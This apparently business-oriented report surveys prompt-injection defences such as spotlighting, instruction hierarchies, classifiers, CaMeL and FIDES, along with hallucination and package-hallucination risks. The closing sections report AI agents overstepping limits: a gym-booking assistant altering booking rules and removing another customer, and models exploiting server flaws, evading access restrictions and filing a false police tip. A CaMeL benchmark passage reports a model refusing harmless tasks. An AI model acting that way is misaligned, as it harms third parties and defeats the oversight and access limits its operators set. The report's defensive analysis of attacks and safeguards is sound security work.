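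Delimiting puts a symbol before and after the text. Datamarking replaces every space with an unusual character, so a customer's complaint might read "The^lamp^arrived^broken". Encoding converts the whole text into a code such as base64, which represents data with a limited set of letters, digits and symbols. A capable model can read the encoded text, which looks nothing like the developer's instructions.

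The researchers tried these methods on 1,000 documents, each containing an injected instruction to forget the task and reply with a single keyword. Merely warning GPT-3.5 Turbo about such instructions made almost no difference. Delimiting roughly halved the attack success rate, from about 60%. When the model was summarising documents, datamarking lowered the rate from around 50% to 3.1%, and encoding lowered it to zero. When the model answered questions about the documents, the rate was 8.0% with datamarking and 1.8% with encoding.

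Datamarking did not reduce the model's accuracy on four standard language tests. Encoding considerably worsened the performance of GPT-3.5 Turbo, which often misread the encoded text, but did little harm to GPT-4's. Hines and colleagues therefore recommend encoding only for the most capable models. They advise against relying on delimiters, because an attacker who discovers the symbols can type them into the document.

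These were large gains for a few lines of code. But the models date from 2023, and the attack was a plain demand for a keyword. An email stating that the retailer's policy requires a refund to a new account is a harder test, because it resembles the information the assistant is supposed to use.

Google also tested a version of spotlighting on its Gemini models, as *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes. The application inserted a special marker after every eight characters of an email's sender, subject and body. This made Gemini less likely to follow injections, apparently mainly because it broke the attack's words into unfamiliar pieces that the model was less likely to recognise as a command, rather than because the model had identified where the text came from. Google's researchers expected the defence to work poorly against attacks in some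 other languages. If they are right about the cause, an attacker could look for wording that still works with the markers inserted.

### Training an order of priority

A developer can also train the model to rank instructions by their source and obey the more privileged source when two conflict. *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), from researchers at OpenAI, proposes this approach. It compares existing models to a computer on which every program runs with full privileges, a problem that operating systems solved by giving programs different levels of access.

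*Training LLMs to Enforce Multi-Level Instruction Hierarchies via Gravity-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) describes that first version, which had three levels. The researchers generated artificial examples of conflicts between the levels and trained GPT-3.5 first on examples of the right response, then with feedback on its answers. *The Instruction Hierarchy* reports that this made the model much more resistant, even to kinds of attack missing from the training, with little loss of general ability. The 2026 paper extends the ranking to five levels, and its training method treats some violations as worse than others. For example, letting a tool's output override the platform's safety rules counts as more serious than a violation lower in the order.

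For the retailer, the system prompt would rank highest, a signed-in customer's messages next, and the text of a delivery note lowest. If the note told the model to ignore the returns policy, the model should still follow the policy. But the ranking applies only when instructions conflict. A note that says "customer reported this lamp broken on arrival" does not contradict the retailer's instructions, so the model may request a refund because of it.

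The ranking also depends on the application labelling each text correctly. *When Context Gets Root* (2026) explains that a model gives more weight to text under a privileged label, partly because of deliberate training and partly because assistants nearly always obey system instructions in the conversations it learns from. The paper cites attacks that imitate these labels inside a tool's output. Developers can also mislabel text by accident. If the retailer's code pastes a stranger's email into the system prompt, the training that should protect the assistant will make it more likely to obey the email. The code should pass the email to the model as the result of a tool call.

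It is difficult to say how much of the recent improvement comes from this kind of training, because Opus 5 differs from Opus 4.8 in many ways besides its resistance to injection, and Anthropic's comparison of the two does not isolate one cause. Such training also does not guarantee a good result in competition. Meta's SecAlign 70B, which its developers trained specifically to resist injections, was one of the open-weight models (models that anyone can download) in the contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed. As a group, these models were easier to attack than the Claude and GPT models.

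### Injection classifiers

A classifier is a program, usually a smaller model, that sorts text into categories. An injection classifier examines a document, email or tool result before the main model acts on it, and flags anything that looks like an instruction from an attacker. Anthropic uses these classifiers, which it calls probes, in many of its products. Its coding agent has a second classifier that examines the model's tool calls and blocks any that seem dangerous.

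Anthropic ran the coding test described above with and without the probes. Each model faced 8,000 attempts.

| Model, with reasoning | Attempts that succeeded without probes | With probes | Scenarios with a success, without probes | With probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |

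The probes stopped roughly four-fifths of the successful attempts on Fable 5.1 and a larger share on Opus 5. The number of scenarios in which the attacker eventually succeeded fell by less. On Sonnet 5 without reasoning, slightly more attempts succeeded with the probes (0.20%) than without them (0.15%), but the difference is about four attempts out of 8,000 and is probably due to chance.

Safeguards helped less when Opus 4.6 operated a graphical interface. VentureBeat reports that they reduced the chance of at least one successful attack in 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

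Anthropic argues that an attack has to get past two layers, one that checks incoming text and one that checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed one attack in ten, and their mistakes were unrelated, only one attack in a hundred would get through. But some attacks are hard for both layers to detect. Dziemian and colleagues deliberately chose harmful actions that resembled the agent's normal work, such as marking an email as read. Similarly, a polite email and the £40 refund it leads to might both look harmless.

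False alarms also cost money. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 emails a month, ten of which contain injections. A classifier that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will hold back about 109 emails, about 100 of them from ordinary customers. Employees who check these emails may stop looking carefully because most are harmless. A retailer choosing a classifier therefore needs to know its false-alarm rate as well as how many attacks it catches.

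In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) got past all 12 of the published defences they examined, including spotlighting. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. A low rate in a supplier's brochure is therefore hard to interpret unless the supplier explains who carried out the attacks and whether they tried to beat that particular product.

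### What a lower rate is worth

Model-level defences still prevent real harm. If the retailer receives 20 emails a year that contain injections, a success rate of 50% means ten successful attacks a year, while 1% means one every five years. Most of the injections that Khodayari and colleagues found on public websites were crude, and a test with old, familiar attacks is a reasonable guide to such attacks. The results of the harder tests become relevant only if a skilled attacker targets the retailer.

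Lower success rates also force attackers to make more attempts, on average two at 50%, 100 at 1% and 1,000 at 0.1%. Each failure takes time and risks detection, so someone hoping to steal £40 will probably give up or choose an easier victim. These defences are also cheap for the retailer, which gets the benefit of better training by switching to a newer model.

A low success rate can still matter to a company that processes a great deal of outside text. Suppose an agent reads 5,000 web pages and messages a day, and one in a thousand is hostile. At five attacks a day, even a success rate of 0.1% would lead to a successful attack about every 200 days. Dziemian and colleagues make the same point about large deployments.

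The developers do not promise to eliminate the remaining risk. According to The Decoder, OpenAI acknowledged in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be fully solved. David C of the NCSC holds the same view. Anthropic warns that good results against known attacks can create a "false sense of security". Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta helped write the competition study, which calls for defences in the design of the whole system as well as in the model.

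These companies have a commercial interest in presenting their models as safe, so the weaknesses they admit deserve more weight than their best scores. Even if only 0.1% of attacks succeed, the retailer might let its assistant request refunds of up to £40, but should not give it unrestricted power to make payments.

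## Tests of system designs that limit what output can do

A company can assume that its model will sometimes obey an attacker, and design the surrounding software to limit the harm. The model may be as easy to fool as before, but fewer of its mistakes lead to wrongful payments or leaked data. These designs control which text each model reads and what can pass from one model to another, whereas a check at a single sink examines only what arrives there.

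Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that once an agent has taken in untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger an action that harms the system or its surroundings. They think general-purpose agents are unlikely to meet this standard with current models, so they recommend building agents for specific tasks.

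### How CaMeL works

Researchers have repeatedly tested CaMeL, a design of this kind that Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. It builds on Simon Willison's "dual LLM" proposal.

Suppose a manager at the retailer asks an assistant to summarise today's complaints about lamps and email the summary to the warehouse. CaMeL would handle the request in four steps, as Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues explain in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026):

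1. A planning model receives the manager's request and a description of the tools, but no customer emails. It writes a short program.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program. It fetches the emails and stores them in a variable that the planning model never reads.
3. When the program needs to extract meaning from the emails, the interpreter passes them to a reading model that has no tools. The answer goes into another variable.
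4. The interpreter records where each value came from. Before every tool call, it checks those records against the policy for that tool.

The program might look like this:

```
emails = find_emails(topic="lamp", date=today)
summary = reader("Summarise these complaints", emails)
send_email(to="warehouse", body=summary)
```

If one of the complaints contains an instruction to send the customer list to an outside address, the reading model may follow it in its output, but it cannot send anything. The planning model finished the program before the reading model opened the complaint, so the interpreter still sends one email, to the warehouse. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), an injection that reaches CaMeL's reading model can only alter the value of a variable.

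An altered value can still be dangerous. If the manager had asked for a reply to the person who complained, the program might have taken the address from the email, and an attacker could have supplied a different one. The policies in the fourth step are Python functions that guard against this. The retailer could write one that stops the program from sending order details to any address that came from an email.

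### What the guarantee covers

Even without policies, CaMeL provides what Peters-Gill and colleagues call control-flow integrity, which means the agent can follow only a plan determined by trusted information. Untrusted text can affect which branch of the plan the interpreter takes but cannot add one. If the plan requests a refund when an email reports damage and otherwise sends the returns policy, a hostile email can still trigger the refund request by reporting damage.

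The guarantee also assumes that whoever makes the request is trustworthy. That assumption is reasonable for the manager but not for a customer who writes to the support assistant, so the retailer would have to use its own standing instructions as the request and treat the customer's email as data.

In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) adapted the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen, mouse and keyboard. Their planning model could not see the screen, so it had to plan for whatever might appear there. Its plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with 5 and 4 in AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in many tests. The agents kept at most 57% of the performance that leading models achieved without this protection.

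The researchers also showed that misleading content on a web page could steer an agent down an existing branch to a malicious site. Policies do little to prevent this, because a click on the same part of the screen might log the user in or delete a file, depending on what is displayed. A call to the retailer's refund function is much easier to protect because it always does the same thing.

Connecting several protected agents can break the guarantee even when each agent follows its own plan. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system with one agent to coordinate the work, one to query a database and one to send messages. They hid an injection in the database and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The coordinator pasted the summary into its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated all of it as a trusted request and also emailed the applicants' details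 to an outsider.

The proposed solution gives every agent separate inputs for instructions and data. The interpreter then rejects any instruction that depends on what a tool returned. However, it can miss dependence that arises through a condition, a gap inherited from CaMeL's code. For example, a program might set a variable to "urgent" if an email contains a threat. The word comes from the program, but the email determines whether the variable contains it. The guarantee is therefore more secure for the design than for the existing software.

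### Tasks completed and the cost

Peters-Gill and colleagues also divided AgentDojo's tasks among groups of agents and ran them with and without CaMeL. They attacked each model 949 times in each condition and separately measured whether the agents completed ordinary tasks.

| Model | Attacks that succeeded, without CaMeL | With CaMeL | Tasks completed, without CaMeL | With CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
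| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 91.1% | 84.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 86.6% | 73.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 78.4% | 38.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 76.3% | 42.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 27.8% | 13.4% |

The completion rates for Fable 5 exclude 52 of the 97 tasks. The model refused these harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the benchmark with attacks. The researchers set no policies, so the table shows only the effect of protecting the plan. All the attacks that still succeeded had passed from one agent to another as instructions. With separate inputs for instructions and data, no attack succeeded, but GPT-5.5 completed only 66.0% of tasks.

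The number of tasks GPT-4.1 completed fell by about half, while the two strongest models' completion rates fell by 7 and 13 percentage points. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to commit to a program before anyone knew what the data contained. In another test, some agents that could not find data for the requested dates returned data for nearby dates instead, and the program continued without treating this as an error.

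CaMeL did not measurably improve GPT-5.5's security, because none of the benchmark's attacks had worked without it. But those attacks are fixed, and the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed produced successful attacks on every model. Accepting the 13-point loss in exchange for protection against attacks outside the benchmark could be worthwhile for an agent that moves money, but probably not for one that only sorts emails.

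CaMeL also takes more tokens and time to run than some other defences. In a comparison across 15 models, *CapLite* (2026) reports that CaMeL used an average of 93,700 tokens per task, while an undefended agent used 28,000. Of 13,935 attacks, 20 succeeded against CaMeL. The paper's own design, also called CapLite, stopped every attack with 17,100 tokens per task and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL. Progent, which restricts an agent's privileges, completed 40.6% of tasks under attack, compared with about 29% for CapLite, but let 676 attacks through. *ToolFence* (2026) found CaMeL significantly slower than defences that rely on prompts or filters.

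A filter may sometimes be a better choice than a design like CaMeL. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) reports that, on a set of newly written attacks, CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5% but completed only 27.5% of tasks. A filter called PromptArmor let 7.5% of attacks succeed and completed 90% of tasks. All these rates are multiples of 2.5%, so there may have been as few as 40 cases, and PromptArmor could have let through only two more attacks than CaMeL.

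*INFUSE* (2026) tested a simplified CaMeL-style control on five models and found that it barely changed the attack success rate. The control derived a policy from the user's request and blocked commands that violated it, but left out most of CaMeL's machinery, and the paper warns against applying the result to the full system. A company whose supplier advertises a product "based on CaMeL" should therefore ask which parts of CaMeL the product includes.

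### Six patterns for business applications

Many applications do not need a model that writes a new program for every request. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six design patterns, and CaMeL is an example of the fifth.

| Pattern | How it works | Business use | What an attacker can still influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never receives the results | A chatbot that links customers to their last order or password settings | Which listed action runs |
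| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before it reads outside data | Emailing today's schedule to a manager | The text of the email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | Finding this month's invoices | The answer for the attacker's own document |
| Dual LLM | A model with tools handles answers from a reading model without opening them | Booking a hotel from descriptions that hotels supply | The answers, such as a hotel's rating |
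| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program that calls tools and reading models | Email and calendar tasks with several steps | Values in the program and the choice between its branches |
| Context minimisation | The application removes the customer's message before the model writes the answer | Quoting car prices without being talked into a discount | Which offers the application looks up |

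Map-reduce would partly protect a recruiter against instructions hidden in CVs. If a separate model scores each CV, an applicant can still raise their own score but cannot lower anyone else's. Similarly, a model could reduce each product review to fixed categories, such as "good price" or "easy to use", so that a hostile review could not discredit a rival product.

An injection can survive context minimisation if the application summarises the untrusted text before deleting it. For example, a medical chatbot might summarise a patient's symptoms, delete the patient's message and write its answer from the summary. If it deleted the summary too, the answer could not respond to anything the patient had said. Recording the symptoms in a form with no free-text fields would avoid both problems, provided the form covers those symptoms.

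Beurer-Kellner and colleagues support the patterns with ten case studies, which analyse possible designs but do not measure attacks. They advise combining patterns because no single pattern is likely to be enough for every application.

### Labels that travel with data

Information-flow labelling attaches a record of trust and secrecy to every piece of data. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system of this kind at Microsoft and called it FIDES. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label lists who may read it. Anything derived from several sources takes the strictest combination of their labels, so the system applies the lowest-trust rule automatically. For two sources, the permitted readers are

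```
readers(result) = readers(source 1) ∩ readers(source 2)
```

where ∩ means the people on both lists.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example without an attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One email, from Priya, contains unpublished sales figures, and only Alex and Priya may read it. In another, Marco asks about sales. Only Alex may read a reply that draws on both emails, so the system will not send it to Marco without asking.

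FIDES checks policies before each tool call. One policy allows an action with serious consequences only if no untrusted data influenced it. Another allows a tool to send data only to people who may read it. Unlike CaMeL, FIDES plans one step at a time, and the planning model may read the contents of a variable. If those contents are untrusted, FIDES treats the conversation as untrusted from then on, and the policies restrict what the agent can do next.

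Costa and colleagues tested this on AgentDojo with GPT-4o and a fixed attack. They counted 152 successful injections against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policies turned off, and none against either agent with the policies on. In the banking tasks, the policies cut the ordinary agent's completion rate from 98.8% to 37.5%, while FIDES completed 52.5% with them on. In the travel tasks, FIDES with policies completed 41% using GPT-4o and 68% using OpenAI's o1, a stronger model.

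The researchers labelled a field as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. The perfect security result therefore shows that the policies work when fields are labelled correctly, but the test did not measure whether a company would label its own fields correctly.

FIDES also does not stop information from leaking through the agent's choice of actions. Suppose an agent contacts one supplier if a customer is in debt and another if not. The supplier it contacts can learn something about the customer, even if the message contains no private data. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such systems, argues that ignoring these leaks is most serious where data and control are interchangeable, as in a language model.

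### Rules about combinations

A simpler rule depends only on what an agent can do. Archestra's *Secure Agent with Microsoft Foundry* defines the "lethal trifecta" as access to untrusted content, access to private data and the ability to communicate externally. Heaton warns that this combination can leak data, and removing any one of the three prevents this kind of leak.

In Microsoft's coding example, labels can apply the rule to each task separately. An agent may read a public bug report, or it may read private code and post a comment for colleagues. But once it has read both the report and the code, it may not post in public. An agent that works only on public projects can post freely.

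The retailer's support assistant has all three abilities, because it reads customers' emails, looks up orders and writes replies. It needs all three to do its job, but the retailer can limit them. If the assistant can read only the signed-in customer's orders and reply only to that customer, a leak would show the customer only their own order information.

The trifecta covers only leaks. An agent with no access to private data could still send a refund to the wrong account, so the retailer also needs a rule about actions. One such rule, from David C and NCC Group, limits a model's privileges according to the least trusted text in its prompt.

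### A refund to a new account

Suppose an intruder breaks into a customer's account on the retailer's portal, writes that the lamp from order 51877 arrived broken, and asks for the £40 to go to a new bank account. In hidden text in the message, the intruder tells the assistant that the retailer has already verified that bank account.

In a two-model design, the planning model receives only the retailer's standing instruction to refund damaged items. It writes this program:

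```
order_id = reader("Which order arrived damaged?", email)
if not five_digits(order_id):
    send_to_employee(email)
else:
    order = look_up(order_id)
    refund(order_id, order.paid - order.refunded, customer_id_from_login)
```

The model that reads the email has no tools. If the hidden text makes it return the new account number, that number fails the five-digit test and the email goes to an employee. If the model returns 51877, the program takes the amount from the order record and calls the refund function described earlier. That function checks that the order belongs to the customer and pays £40 to the original card, so the money goes to the real customer rather than the intruder.

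Only the order number passes from the email to the payment. NCC Group likewise recommends that trusted code look up sensitive details without involving the model. Neither model reads the order's delivery note, so an injection there would have no effect.

A dishonest customer can still invent the damage and name a different order, perhaps one for a £900 sofa. The refund function will accept that order because the customer did buy the sofa. A five-digit order number has 100,000 possible values, or about 17 bits, which is too little for a useful instruction but enough to select an expensive order. The retailer should cap automatic refunds at perhaps £100 and send larger ones to an employee.

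The attacker can also fail the five-digit test on purpose and try to persuade the employee. If the reading model wrote the reply to the customer, the attacker could influence the reply too, so the program should use a standard message with the amount and the last digits of the card.

The design makes the assistant less flexible. A customer whose card has expired may have a good reason to name a new account, and another may want only a partial refund for a scratched item. Both will have to wait for an employee. But the program is the same for every email, so a developer could write it once and remove the planning model, which would also save money.

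### When the plan depends on outside text

Some tasks require the agent to read untrusted text before it can plan its actions, such as when a user asks it to carry out the jobs listed in an email. Costa and colleagues classified AgentDojo's tasks and found that the plan depended on data the agent read in 5% of the office tasks, 10% of the travel tasks, about 43% of the messaging tasks and 44% of the banking tasks. Many of the banking tasks tell the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies are meant to prevent.

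The planning model can sometimes work from a narrow answer. To add meeting requests to a user's calendar, for example, it can query the reading model about whether an email contains one and inspect only the yes-or-no answer. If the answer is yes, a second query copies the details into the calendar. A hostile email could create a false appointment but could not make the agent forward the user's mail.

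When an email gives an agent a list of jobs, someone has to decide whether to trust the list. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) let the user endorse the email, which changes its label to trusted. If the email lists ten jobs, the user answers one question instead of approving ten actions, but a user who overlooks an eleventh, hidden job endorses that too.

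Kolluri and colleagues also object to how lost usefulness is usually measured. Protected agents complete up to 30% fewer tasks on AgentDojo, but in that comparison they get no human help, while the unprotected agent can act without the approvals a real business would want. When the researchers counted the approvals needed, basic labelling reduced them by up to a third with no loss of completed tasks. Their own agent, which uses the labels when it plans, needed even fewer. The count assumes that people would approve every legitimate action, so it measures interruptions but not whether anyone would notice an attack.

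Other proposals relax the separation. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) lets the model that reads untrusted text keep some tools, as long as the labels permit each call. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) suggests looser restrictions for documents with a verified signature, such as a supplier's technical instructions. A signature identifies the author, but the company still has to decide how far to trust them.

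### The work of writing labels and policies

Someone has to describe every tool before these systems can protect it. CaMeL's planning model needs the format of each tool's results in advance, because it writes code to process results it will never read. For each tool, Microsoft's experimental software for adding labels to existing tools requires an output format, a function that passes on the labels, and a policy. This work is manageable for a support assistant with four tools, but it could be a large project for a company with hundreds.

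Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced the release of FIDES as an experimental part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for developers. If a developer forgets to label a tool, which is an easy mistake to overlook, the framework treats the tool's results as trusted and public. A retailer that connected a courier's tracking service without labeling it would let the courier's text influence refunds. Microsoft has asked developers whether it should reverse this default, which would be safer but would block more legitimate work.

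*APPA* (2026) offers a compromise that lets a company add labels gradually. The system keeps a list of sources not yet labeled and allows an action only if it would also be allowed once the labels were complete.

Labels can also be too strict. If every result takes the strictest label of its sources, everything in a long conversation may end up marked untrusted and secret, which *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* calls "label explosion". Microsoft acknowledges a similar problem in its framework, where one untrusted bug report makes the rest of the session untrusted unless the developer removes it. Microsoft advises against using FIDES for agents that have no privileged tools and can do nothing worse than give a wrong answer.

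### Wrong answers that people act on

A wrong answer can still do harm even when CaMeL keeps its guarantee. In the warehouse example, a hostile complaint could make the reading model report that there were no problems with lamps that day. The program would send that summary to the right people, and the warehouse might keep shipping a faulty product.

Costa and colleagues did not count an attack as successful if it only changed the text of an answer. This is reasonable in a test of tool calls, but it means their result of zero successful attacks provides little evidence about the risk to a business that mainly uses a model to write summaries. A policy could also require the text of each message to be trusted, but then the assistant could never send a summary of customers' emails.

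The retailer can reduce the damage by having a separate model classify each complaint and ordinary code count the results. A hostile email would then change the total by one. If the warehouse also wants a written summary, the application can link each statement to the email it came from, so an employee can check the original before stopping a shipment.

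## Errors that need no attacker

A language model can produce a false statement, a flawed program or a harmful tool call from a prompt that contains no malicious text. Companies would therefore still have to check model output even if suppliers eliminated prompt injection. France's ANSSI gives this reason for requiring a person to approve critical actions.

### Guessing at facts

*Why language models hallucinate*, a paper from OpenAI, argues that the usual training would produce a model that makes errors even if the training text contained none. The reasoning is that writing an answer is in a sense harder than judging one, because the model must implicitly decide whether every answer it might give is valid, rather than just one. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, but it would be no use to a retailer.

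Models differ in how often they guess. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with difficult factual questions and publishes a "hallucination rate", which it defines as

```
incorrect / (incorrect + partial answers + not attempted)
```

The formula leaves out questions the model answered correctly. Artificial Analysis reported rates of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at their highest effort setting, in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). In late October it had reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

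The 59% rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model didn't answer correctly, not among all its answers. If a model answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly, a 59% rate means it gets 177 of the other 300 wrong, which is 17.7% of the total. A model with a high rate can make fewer false statements than one with a low rate if it answers more questions correctly. On the same 1,000 questions, a model with 900 correct answers and a 59% rate makes 59 errors, while one with 500 correct answers and a 20% rate makes 100. GPT-6.2 Astra guessed often but had the second-highest accuracy on the test.

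In October, Artificial Analysis (2026) removed questions that were public or had become too easy, added new ones and corrected others. Rates from before that change, which suppliers may still quote, are not directly comparable with later ones.

The test conditions also differ from those in most business systems. The questions measure what a model can recall without search tools or supplied documents, according to *AA-Omniscience* (2025), the paper that introduced the test. The retailer's assistant has the returns policy in its prompt, so it should seldom get the returns period wrong. The rate is more relevant to questions that the retailer's documents don't answer, such as whether a lamp works with a dimmer switch when the product page doesn't mention dimmers. The retailer could write 100 such questions and count how often the assistant answers anyway.

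### The chatbot and the bereavement fare

A company may have to pay for a false answer. On 11 November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, used a chatbot on Air Canada's website while looking for flights. According to the chatbot, customers who had already travelled could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. Air Canada did not allow this, and the chatbot's reply included a link to a page with the correct policy. Moffatt booked at full price and applied within a week, but Air Canada refused to refund the difference.

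Moffatt took Air Canada to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation. To prove this, a customer has to show that the company owed them a duty of care, that it negligently made an untrue or misleading statement, and that they lost money by reasonably relying on it.

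Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, called this "a remarkable submission", because the chatbot was part of the company's website. The chatbot had linked to the page with the correct policy, but Rivers found no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. He awarded the customer C$650.88 in damages, or C$812.02 with interest and fees.

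The decision has limits as a precedent. Business Law Today notes that it does not come from a court, and the law firm McMillan points out that it leaves unclear whether the chatbot used AI. Air Canada did not tell the tribunal how the chatbot worked. The conversation predates ChatGPT's release, so the chatbot may have been an older kind of program. The type of program matters little for liability, since Rivers's reasoning depends on where the statement appeared, not how the software produced it.

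Rivers left two questions open for retailers. Air Canada also relied on terms in its contract but never produced them, so the tribunal did not decide whether a disclaimer could have protected the company. The law required reasonable care, not perfect accuracy, but Rivers did not specify how much checking would have been enough. A retailer that publishes its assistant's replies without any checks would struggle to show that it had taken reasonable care.

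The retailer has to check its model's replies before customers read them, because customers are entitled to rely on those replies even if the retailer regards them as untrusted.

### Packages that do not exist

Programmers build much of their software from packages, which are code that other people have published in public registries. The largest registries are PyPI, for Python, and npm, for JavaScript. When a model writes a program, it also names the packages the program needs, and some of them do not exist.

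In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) measured how often 16 models named software packages that do not exist. They gave the models programming tasks, some taken from real questions on the forum Stack Overflow and others written by a model from descriptions of popular packages. In 576,000 code samples, an average of 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open-source models. The models invented 205,474 different names.

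Many of the invented package names recurred. The researchers took 500 prompts that had led to an invented package and ran each ten more times. IT Brew's *Why software developers need to watch out for package hallucinations* (2025) reports that 43% of the invented names came back every time.

When models invent the same package name repeatedly, an attacker can publish malware under that name and wait for a developer to install it, which is the attack OWASP and the German guide describe. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) notes that anyone with an email address can publish a package, and that neither PyPI nor npm reviews first-time uploads. The attacker doesn't have to tamper with the developer's model, the prompt or anything else the model reads. Churilov estimates that collecting names on the scale of the study would cost about $1,160.

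Churilov also repeated the 2024 measurement, using the same questions, on five models released between October 2025 and March 2026. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they mentioned did not exist, about the same as for commercial models in 2024. Open-weight models had done much worse in 2024, but the one tested this time, DeepSeek V3.2, did not. Between 2.2% and 3.4% of answers contained at least one invented package. An earlier version of the paper gave higher rates, partly because it had counted correct code as wrong when a Python package had one name in the registry and another inside a program. The models answered without searching the registry, which a coding agent can often do.

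Few attackers seem to be using the method so far. Within about six months, somebody had registered 25 of the 2,282 names that the five models invented. One of the 25 packages contained malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and some may belong to researchers who reserved the names to protect them. More worryingly, the models also suggested at least 23 names that had once been used for malware, which the registries had since removed.

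The obvious check, looking up each name in the registry, fails once an attacker has registered the name, as Spracklen and colleagues point out. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) studied coding models that run on a developer's own computer. Half of the names that their detector flagged were already in PyPI, as low-quality lookalikes of well-known projects. A look-up would have passed all of these, but the researchers caught them with a classifier that also considers what the registry records about a package.

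Developers can also reduce how often models invent package names. In *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), retrieving relevant information and adding it to the prompt cut the average share of invented Python packages across eight models from 24.7% to 11.5%. Some of the models were very small, which may explain the high starting rate. *PackMonitor* (2026) aims to eliminate invented names by monitoring package names as the model writes them. But any method that relies on the registry to determine whether a package is genuine has the same weakness as the look-up, because an attacker can add a name to the registry.

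A company can avoid this weakness by keeping its own list of approved packages and refusing to install anything else. Developers will sometimes have to wait while somebody examines a new package, but the delay is probably worth it for software that handles payments.

### Code that works but is insecure

A program that uses only genuine packages can still contain security flaws. Spracklen and colleagues cite a finding that, 40% of the time, early code-writing models produced code with weaknesses from MITRE's list of the 25 most dangerous kinds. Those models are several generations old, so the figure is not a usable estimate for current ones. Improvements in models since then have not necessarily removed the problem. The best model in Churilov's 2026 study invented packages about as often as the best model of 2024, although invented names and insecure code are different faults.

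Insecure code is hard to notice because it often does what the developer asked. Suppose a developer at the retailer asks a model to write a function that looks up an order. The model returns a parameterised query that finds the order by its number. This resists SQL injection and gives the right answer when customers look up their own orders. But the model has left out a check that the order belongs to the logged-in customer, so anyone can read a stranger's order by changing the number.

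This function would pass an ordinary test. To find the flaw, the developer needs a test that logs in as one customer, requests another customer's order and checks that the request is refused. The model that wrote the function should not be the only one to devise the tests, since a model that overlooked the condition may overlook this test as well. ANSSI's advice to keep AI from writing whole functions for access rights makes sense for the same reason. A human reviewer may also fail to notice that the condition is missing.

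### Actions that nobody requested

An agent can act on a mistake before anyone reads its output. In August 2026 an AI assistant was booking classes for a user of an Australian gym. GovTech Review's *ASD says beware of AI agents taking unexpected actions* (2026) reports that the assistant changed the gym's booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo the removal. The user wanted a place in a class but had not approved either change.

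Australia's ASD connects the incident with specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its stated goal in a way its user did not intend. To the gym, a request from somebody else's agent is ordinary untrusted input. A server rule that refused early bookings and stopped one customer from removing another would have blocked both changes, whether the request came from an agent, a thief or a customer.

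On 9 October 2026 Anthropic disclosed a series of similar actions by its own models. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups them into four kinds:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee
- using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool that fetches web pages

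Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

In an automated test on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police site. The test required the model to invent example tasks for randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one of those pages described the murder and had a form for tips. The model reported remembering somebody near the scene who matched the description, but it had no such memory and the page described no such person. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic told them in October. They then found it in the site's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to investigators.

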